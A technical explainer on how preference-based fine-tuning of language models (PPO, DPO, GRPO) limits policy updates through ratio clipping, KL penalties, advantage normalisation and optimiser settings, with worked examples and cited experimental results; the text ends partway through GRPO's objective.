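# How preference-based fine-tuning limits policy updates: clipping, saturation, normalisation and forgetting

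## What is a policy update, and what goes wrong when it is too large?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A freshly pretrained model only continues text in the style of its training documents. Developers usually train it next to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on judgements, made by people or another model, about which of several answers is better. This preference training makes many small changes to the model's parameters, which should make better answers more probable and worse ones less so. If one change is too large, or if small ones add up in a bad direction, the model can lose abilities or produce text that scores well but reads badly. All the common methods limit these changes, but they do not all limit the same quantity, so it helps to look first at what a single update consists of.

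### One prompt, two responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. This product is usually tiny, so practitioners work with natural logarithms, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of fifty tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −35. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a *policy*. A policy update is a change to the model's parameters $\theta$ that shifts this distribution.

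The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of preference data. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. A labeller marks the first as preferred ($y_w$) and the second as rejected ($y_l$).

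The Bradley-Terry model, which is older than language models, turns such choices into numbers. It supposes that every response has a score $r$ and that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and scores of 2 and 0 give the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the chances unchanged.

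In the reward-model pipeline, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate network, the reward model, on many such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response, trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The policy then writes new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The labelled pair affects this last step only through the reward model. The *advantage* of a response or token is how much better it scored than a baseline expectation. If the policy writes two new answers about the professor's email that score 2 and 0, and the baseline is their average, 1, the better answer has an advantage of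 +1 and the worse one −1.

Direct training on pairs uses neither a reward model nor fresh responses. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, the computer calculates the model's log-probabilities for the polite and curt answers, then adjusts the parameters so that the polite answer becomes more likely relative to the curt one. The pairs may be months old and come from a different model.

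### The update as a weighted sum

Both routes end in the same kind of arithmetic. In reinforcement learning the aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and its gradient has a convenient form, the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in this direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without biasing the result. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and so is any constant times that average.

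Written for a finite batch, an update by plain gradient ascent is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_i$ is the *gradient weight* of sample $i$. In supervised fine-tuning every weight is 1. In the policy gradient the weight is the advantage. In DPO the preferred response has a positive weight and the rejected one has the same weight with a minus sign. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in just these terms, under the name "gradient coefficient". *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) does the same for GRPO token by token: clipping appears as a gate that multiplies the weight by zero or one, and a penalty for distance from the reference model appears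 as a term subtracted from it.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO and DPO updates have the same form when rewards take only two values and there is no clipping. Both updates then move the parameters along differences between the gradient of a better response and that of a worse one, and differ only in the positive weights they put on those differences. But the two methods still get their responses from different sources, and weighting a newly generated response can have a very different effect from weighting an old one.

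### Three different limits

A method can limit the weight of one sample, so that no single response or token dominates the sum.

A fine-tuning method can limit how far the policy moves from the *sampling policy* within a batch. The sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the snapshot that generated the batch. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. The *probability ratio* $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, for a token or a whole response, starts at 1 and moves away from it after the first step, as the current policy $\pi_\theta$ changes. A new snapshot generates the next batch, so the ratio starts again from 1, however far the policy has already moved.

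It can also limit total *drift* from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The standard measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\big],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

Limiting one of these quantities does not limit the others, and the main reason is that all responses share one set of parameters. Take some response $y'$ to some prompt $x'$ that does not occur in the batch at all. To first order, the update changes its log-probability by

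$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_i w_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The response $y'$ has no weight of its own here, so the change in its probability depends on how closely its gradient aligns with those of the samples. If a thousand samples have gradients that point roughly the same way, their modest weights add up to a large change in the probability of any other response whose gradient also points that way. Capping each weight limits that sum too loosely to be of much use.

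Longer responses make the problem worse because the changes in each token's probability multiply. If every token of a 200-token response becomes 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 7 times as probable; at 5% per token, it becomes about 17,000 times as probable. Limiting the change per token therefore only weakly limits the change in the whole response.

Even if the policy changes only slightly within each batch, the changes can add up to a large drift. Near a given policy, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. After a hundred updates with a KL divergence of 0.0001 each, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is about 0.01 if the updates' directions are unrelated, and about 1 if they all point the same way. Training on a consistent reward tends to produce updates in similar directions.

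Small drift also doesn't guarantee small ratios for individual samples. Suppose one token had probability one in a million under the sampling policy and now has one in a thousand, while the other probabilities have barely changed. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is only about 0.006, but the ratio for that token is 1,000. If the token appears in the batch, its advantage is multiplied by 1,000 in the next step.

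### The penalty on drift and its optimum

The usual way to restrain drift is to subtract a penalty from the reward. For each prompt the *KL-regularised objective* is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away. Both Lambert and Zeng and colleagues give its exact solution, and the derivation is short. Writing out the divergence and pulling out $-\beta$ turns the objective into

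$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big].$$

The last two terms look like the logarithm of a distribution, except that $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum $Z(x)$ repairs that and defines

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

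The objective is then $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

The optimum depends strongly on $\beta$. Imagine a case with only the two answers about the professor, where the reference policy gives the polite one 20% and the curt one 80%, and their rewards are 2 and 0. The optimum gives the polite answer 27% with $\beta = 5$, 65% with $\beta = 1$, and 93% with $\beta = 0.5$. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability at any $\beta$.

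The penalty also fits into the weighted sum, where its gradient changes the weight of a sampled response from $r$ to $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the optimum, this weight equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt, so it acts only as a baseline and the expected update is zero. The objective determines the optimal policy but does not limit the size of any one step toward it, and a large enough step can overshoot.

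The same formula leads to DPO. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. DPO therefore replaces the reward scores with the policy's log-ratios.

### Why old samples mislead after a large step

For change within a batch the theory is older than language-model fine-tuning. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked on simulated robots and Atari games and introduced an algorithm now known as TRPO. In language terms, a state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action $a$ is the next token. The exact gain of a new policy over the old one is a sum of the old policy's advantages over the states that the *new* policy visits. Nobody has samples from the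 new policy yet. TRPO therefore maximises a *surrogate objective* over the states that the old policy visited:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right].$$

The surrogate objective has the same gradient as the true objective at the old parameters, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

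The ratio corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it. Suppose the old policy nearly always opens its answer to the professor with an apology. Nearly all the advantage estimates for later tokens then come from drafts that open that way. If one large step makes the policy open with a joke instead, the batch contains almost no evidence about what should follow a joke, and further steps on that batch still rely on estimates from the apologetic drafts.

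One could use a single ratio for the whole response, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does in restating the theory for training on checkable answers. This ratio also covers the earlier tokens, and the surrogate would be exact with unlimited samples. But real batches are small, so the estimate can be unreliable. If one response in a hundred has a ratio of 50 and the rest have ratios of 0.5, that response carries about half the total weight.

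Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true performance $J$:

$$J(\pi_\theta) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} L(\theta) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, is the discount on later rewards. The factor before $L$ appears because $L$ is an average over states. Maximising the right-hand side at every iteration would guarantee that performance never falls. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and according to the 2015 paper, a penalty that large allows only very small steps. The paper's practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximises $L$ while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy to at most $\delta$. The policies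 that satisfy this constraint form the *trust region*.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that TRPO solves this by replacing the surrogate with a linear approximation and the divergence with a quadratic one, $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in each direction in parameter space. An iterative solver finds the step, and a line search shortens it until it satisfies the original constraint. The formal guarantee no longer holds under these approximations, but performance still tended to rise steadily in the experiments.

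PPO replaced this machinery by clipping the probability ratio, which is much simpler to program. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, whereas a KL penalty defines one implicitly.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares limited and unlimited policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each and rewards from the simulator rather than from people. The paper scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Reusing each batch for several passes with neither clipping nor a penalty gave an average score of −0.39, worse than the random policy. The limited versions scored between 0.62 and 0.82. One task, a running half-cheetah, accounts for the negative average, and the policies were networks with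 two layers of 64 units, so the result is weak evidence about how a language model would fare. Zeng and colleagues cite an argument that gradient noise in language-model fine-tuning is too low to justify PPO's conservative updates.

### Limits at the optimiser

Two further limits on the update are not part of the objective. The first is the learning rate $\eta$, which multiplies the whole step. Lambert credits a lower learning rate with making DPO work in practice. The method appeared in May 2023, but the first strong models trained with it, such as Zephyr-Beta, came only after developers had found a lower rate that worked.

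*Gradient-norm clipping* acts on the batch gradient $g$ after all the weights have been applied. If the norm of $g$ exceeds a threshold $c$, the optimiser uses $g \cdot c/\lVert g \rVert$ instead. This preserves the gradient's direction and the proportions between samples, so an outlier response that supplies most of the gradient still supplies most of it after clipping. PPO's clipping, by contrast, can remove one token's contribution without removing those of neighbouring tokens.

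Neither device measures how much the policy's probabilities change. In the quadratic approximation above, a step of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 along a direction where $F$ has the value 100, and 0.00005 where it has the value 0.01. The usual optimiser, AdamW, also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size, so shrinking every gradient in a run by the same factor barely changes the steps. Norm clipping therefore helps mostly against sudden spikes in the gradient, and a method that scales down all gradient weights alike may restrain updates much less than its formula suggests.

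### The instabilities by name

In *ratio explosion*, the probability ratios of some tokens or responses move far from 1 while several steps reuse one batch, and those few samples dominate the gradient.

In *entropy collapse*, the policy narrows until it gives nearly the same response every time. New samples then differ too little to compare usefully, so learning stalls.

*Reward over-optimisation* means that the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to represent levels off or falls. This can happen because a reward model only approximates people's judgements, and enough small, stable updates can cause it.

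*Likelihood displacement* is a fall in the preferred response's probability during training on pairs, even as its margin over the rejected response grows. It can happen simply because both responses' probabilities depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses, weighted by $+w$ and $-w$ in an update with learning rate $\eta$. To first order, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $\eta w (\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$, which is negative whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. The margin changes by $\eta w \lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Lambert calls the effect preference displacement and considers its practical impact poorly understood.

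*Catastrophic forgetting* happens when training a model on something new makes it lose earlier abilities. A model trained on letters to professors might get worse at arithmetic, and the training batches would not reveal the decline because they contain no arithmetic prompts.

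## How does PPO's clipping limit an update?

PPO applies clipping to each sampled token separately. Once a token's probability ratio has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. PPO was developed on simulated robotics and video games, and much of what researchers know about its clipping still comes from those settings.

### The clip and the minimum

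Write $\rho_t$ for the probability ratio of token $t$ and $A_t$ for its advantage. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the allowed interval. The 2017 PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues suggests 0.2, which makes the interval 0.8 to 1.2.

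The first term inside the minimum is the surrogate objective from TRPO. The second term replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.2. Because the endpoint is a constant, the second term alone would give no gradient for any token whose ratio is outside the interval, whether its probability had risen or fallen.

Using the clipped term without the minimum would be a mistake for some tokens. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has fallen to a ratio of 0.5 because updates on other responses pushed it down. The clipped term is constant at $0.8A_t$, so it has no gradient to raise the ratio again. The unclipped term, $0.5A_t$, is lower, so the minimum selects it, and it still has a gradient. The clip therefore takes effect only where the change in ratio has already raised the objective. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic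 bound because it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried the clip without the minimum on simulated control tasks and reported that it "performs extremely bad in practice".

### Eight cases

Where the unclipped term is active, its gradient is $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient weight is the ratio times the advantage. Where the clipped term is active, the weight is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this gives:

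| Ratio | Gradient weight, advantage +1 | Gradient weight, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 |

The three tokens with zero weight have already moved far enough. The good ones have become more probable and the bad one less probable. A zero weight stops the objective from pushing a token's ratio further, but doesn't pull it back toward 1. A good token at ratio 5 is five times as probable as when the policy sampled it, yet the objective has the same value for that token at 5 as at 10 or 1.2. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a "rollback", which makes the objective slope downward beyond the limit so that the gradient reverses.

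The remaining entries are all corrections in the right direction, but their sizes vary widely. The correction for a good token that has become less probable is weak, and it weakens further as the ratio falls, so that at a ratio of 0.01 the weight is only 0.01. If a bad token has become more probable, its correction grows with the ratio without limit. At a ratio of 40 the weight is −40, while most weights in the batch are close to 1 in size.

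A bad token can become more probable because good and bad responses share much of their text. Both answers to the professor might begin with the same greeting, and training on the good one raises that greeting's probability in the bad one too.

### Capping the negative side

Researchers working on simulated bodies and games noticed this gap in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) added an upper bound on the ratio for negative advantages after seeing that very large values destabilised training. Two months later Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the fix its usual name, *dual-clip PPO*. For negative advantages their objective is

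$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_t\big),\; cA_t\Big), \qquad c > 1,$$

and they set $c = 3$. With an advantage of −1, the term cannot fall below −3. It is easy to read this as shrinking the weight at ratio 5 from −5 to −3. In fact the term becomes a constant, so the weight becomes zero, and the largest weight that survives is three times the advantage. The token that has risen most despite a bad score now gets no correction of its own.

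Ye and colleagues needed the second clip because their training system mixed games from many older versions of the policy, so ratios far from 1 were common. Rewards came from events in the game, *Honor of Kings*. The trained agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against ranked human players. Their ablations removed other components but never the second clip, so this result doesn't show how much the second clip contributed. The successor paper, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also used dual clipping to avoid training instability.

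Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, went further and clipped the ratio on both sides, whether the advantage is positive or negative. GRPO uses PPO's clip but gives every token of a response the same advantage, so correct early steps in a failed solution to a mathematics problem receive the same negative advantage as the error. If those steps also occur in successful solutions, their probability rises, and they fall into the unbounded case in the table. PPO has the same gap, but Liu and Chen argue that this happens less often there because PPO estimates the advantage separately for each token.

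Their objective multiplies the clipped ratio by the advantage and drops the minimum. It allows four separate thresholds, all set to 0.2 in the main experiments. The cells where the three rules differ are these:

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | Dual clip, $c=3$ | All-quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

With equal thresholds, this is the same direct clip that failed for Wang and colleagues in simulated control. Liu and Chen defend it as a way to bound each step and do not claim that it estimates the expected reward. They add that restoring the minimum would turn their objective back into GRPO.

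Liu and Chen trained two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems, with a verifier that gave a binary reward for a correct final answer. Each prompt got eight responses, and each batch served for four optimiser passes. The methods shared data and optimiser settings. The tests were three sets of competition problems, 100 problems in all, with 64 attempts at each. Avg@64 is the average accuracy and Pass@64 the percentage of problems that at least one attempt solved. Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices remain during training. The runs on the 4B model let one compare different bounds directly:

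| Upper bound on ratio, negative advantage | Lower bound on ratio, positive advantage | Avg@64 | Pass@64 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (GRPO) | none | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
| 3 (dual clip) | none | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| none | 0.8 | 32.6 | 61.9 | – |
| 1.2 | none | 37.7 | 67.2 | – |
| 1.2 (all-quadrant) | 0.8 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 33.7 | – | 0.045 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 30.6 | – | 0.776 |

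Compared with the base model, which had a Pass@64 of 61.1, the model trained with GRPO was slightly less able to solve a problem in 64 tries, and the one trained with the all-quadrant rule was clearly more able. On the 1.7B model, the all-quadrant rule reached an Avg@64 of 20.7, against 17.5 for GRPO. On the 4B model, it also averaged 84.7 on the mathematics set MATH-500, against 82.6 for GRPO, and scored 60.5 against 58.1 on first attempts at the programming set HumanEval. DAPO, another revision of the clip, came close on the 4B model, with an Avg@64 of 36.5 and a Pass@64 of 69.5, and its average accuracy did not differ from the all-quadrant rule's by a statistically significant amount.

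Liu and Chen's explanation is less convincing than their scores. They blame rare extreme ratios. Only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest was about 40. If those extremes caused the harm, dual clipping, which caps the ratio at 3, should have prevented most of it. Yet it scored the same as GRPO on average accuracy and had slightly lower entropy. Moving the cap from 1.2 to 1.3 removed the whole gain, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that having a cap matters but its exact value does not. Tightening all thresholds to 0.1 made training fail. The paper reports only one training seed, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Its significance tests compare scores on the problems and cannot rule that out.

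### Why a clipped token keeps moving

A zero weight removes one token's own term from the update, but the unclipped tokens in the batch keep changing the shared parameters. Wang and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. Take a token that has reached its clip limit. If

$$\big(\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \rho_t\big)\, A_t > 0,$$

then a small enough gradient step moves its ratio still further outside the interval. In words, the update from the rest of the batch happens to point in the direction that the clipped token was already going. Similar samples have similar gradients, so this is common: across a million samples from simulated control tasks, the condition held between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the task.

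Momentum can also keep pushing a token's ratio past the limit after clipping has set its gradient to zero, because most optimisers step along a running average of recent gradients. With a decay factor of 0.9, a common setting, a token's last gradient before clipping still contributes at 59% of its original strength five steps later. Clipping takes effect only after a ratio has left the interval, so nothing is clipped on the first step, and a single large step can carry a ratio well past the limit.

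The interval of 0.8 to 1.2 determines when gradients stop, but measured ratios go far outside it. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) used a tighter $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on a simulated four-legged walker and recorded ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48. The ratios grew with the number of passes over each batch. Control experiments often take around ten passes, far more than is usual in language-model training, where ratios that large should therefore be less common. Liu and Chen's figures fit this, with nearly all ratios close to 1 and a few very large exceptions.

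PPO computes the probability ratio only for the token that the policy sampled, so the rest of the distribution can change even if that ratio stays at exactly 1. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and an update swaps the last two. If the first token is the one in the batch, its ratio is still 1 and the clip is inactive, but the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about 1.9. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, with three or more possible actions, the divergence can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays within the clipping interval.

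In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to walk and measured how much the policy changed between updates. The largest probability ratios exceeded the clipping limit throughout training, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed about as small as TRPO's explicit constraint of 0.07 would have required.

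### The parts around the clip

PPO's clipped objective requires an advantage for every token, but in preference training the reward model scores only complete responses. PPO therefore estimates the advantages using a *value model*, which Lambert describes as an additional copy of the language model that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. That prediction already includes the penalties for drifting from the reference policy, which PPO implementations usually apply token by token. Storing the extra copy takes a lot of memory, which was a main reason for developing GRPO.

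*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) turns the predictions into advantages. Let $V(s_t)$ be the predicted value before token $t$ and $r_t$ the reward at that token. The one-step surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

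The discount $\gamma$ is often 1 for language models. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how far ahead to look.

Suppose the email to the professor consists of three tokens: an apology, an excuse and a signature. The value model predicts 0.4 at the start, 0.6 after the apology and 0.1 after the excuse, and the final reward is 0. The surprises are 0.2, −0.5 and −0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, these are the advantages, so the apology's advantage is positive because it raised the predicted reward. With $\lambda = 1$, each token's advantage also includes all later surprises, so the advantages are −0.4, −0.6 and −0.1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the apology's advantage is −0.37. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantages depend more on the value model's errors and less on the randomness of the sampled response.

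The choice of $\lambda$ affects clipping because it can change the sign of the advantage, which determines whether the upper or lower limit applies. With $\lambda = 0$, PPO pushes the apology token's probability up until the ratio reaches 1.2, while with $\lambda = 1$ it pushes the probability down until the ratio reaches 0.8.

*Value clipping* applies a similar idea to the value model. The plain loss is the squared difference between the prediction $V_\theta$ and a target. Many implementations instead minimise

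$$\max\Big[(V_\theta - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big].$$

If the old prediction was 0, the target is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient disappears once the prediction passes 0.2. A prediction that has moved away from the target keeps its gradient, as does a token that has moved the wrong way in the policy objective. Engstrom and colleagues note that the standard code used the same $\varepsilon$ for both clips. This is odd because the policy clip limits a ratio, which has no units, while the value clip limits a change measured in units of reward. If rewards are ten times as large, the same $\varepsilon$ allows the value model only a tenth of the relative movement.

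Many implementations also *whiten* the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Multiplying all advantages by ten then has no effect, so the same learning rate can be used across different reward models. Whitening can also reverse an advantage's sign, since a slightly positive advantage becomes negative if it is below the batch mean. Whitening sets the typical size of the advantages but does not cap individual ones. In a batch of 512 tokens, a single outlier can still have a whitened advantage of about 22, which PPO then multiplies by the ratio.

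### The original comparison

Schulman and colleagues also described a version of PPO with no clip at all. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\rho_t A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

After each round of updates, the adaptive form of the penalty halves $\beta$ if the measured divergence was less than two thirds of a target and doubles it if it was more than one and a half times the target. Unlike the clip, this penalty covers every possible next token and pulls the policy back. It is separate from the penalty toward the reference policy, because the policy it measures divergence from changes with each new batch.

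In the 2017 comparison on simulated robotics tasks, clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The best adaptive penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed penalty scored 0.72. Clipping therefore scored higher than both penalties at 0.1 and 0.2, but lower than both at 0.3. Changing $\varepsilon$ by 0.1 changed the score about as much as switching from the best clipping setting to the best penalty.

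With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all of the continuous control tasks. On 49 Atari games, where the reward is the game score, the results depended on the measure. Average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, was highest for PPO on 30 games and for ACER, a method that reuses stored experience, on 18. Average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, was highest for ACER on 28 games and for PPO on 19.

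### How much of this was the clip?

Engstrom and colleagues examined the code behind such results and found nine features that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. They include value clipping, scaling rewards by a running standard deviation, a particular way of initialising the networks, lowering the learning rate over time and clipping the gradient norm. The TRPO code that had been compared with PPO lacked these features. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without them, and also trained a version of PPO that had the features but no ratio clipping. Rewards came from the simulator, and each average covers at least 80 trained agents.

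| Algorithm | Limit on the policy step | Extra features | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ratio clip | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | ratio clip | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | none | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL constraint | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL constraint | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the features improved both algorithms on every task. Without them, PPO and TRPO were close on two of the three tasks, and with them TRPO did better than PPO on the humanoid task. So much of PPO's reported advantage over TRPO came from features that either algorithm could use. A full ablation of four of the features found that the highest scores required reward scaling, initialisation and a falling learning rate, but not value clipping.

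PPO without clipping roughly matched ordinary PPO on the humanoid, came somewhat below it on the hopper and was clearly worse on the walker. Removing the limit was disastrous in the 2017 experiment, but there Schulman and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings fixed. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings, and the learning rates they chose for the unclipped version were five to eight times lower than those for PPO. The smaller steps partly made up for the missing clip. Together, the two results suggest that clipping makes larger steps usable and is one of several ways to keep training stable.

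In the experiments of *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, too, ratio clipping alone was not sufficient for strong performance.

Some of these details do not apply to language models. A pretrained model already has its weights, so initialisation matters at most for the small output layer of the value model, and text tokens do not need the normalisation that joint angles and velocities do. Every preference-training run still involves choices about reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and gradient-norm clipping, so two runs that both use "PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$" can move their policies by very different amounts.

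## What does GRPO's normalisation limit?

GRPO has no value model. Instead, it compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and divides the differences by their standard deviation. This division sets an upper limit on the advantage and changes how much each prompt contributes to training.

### The group advantage

For each prompt the sampling policy writes a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16. A reward model or a verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with mean $\bar r$. The advantage of response $i$ is

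$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2},$$

and every token of the response receives it. The original formula has no $\delta$. Later versions, such as those in *ReMaRL* (2026) and *OR Else* (2026), add this small positive constant so that the computer never divides by zero.

GRPO then puts the advantage into a larger objective, to which response $i$ contributes

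$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(\ell_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big).$$

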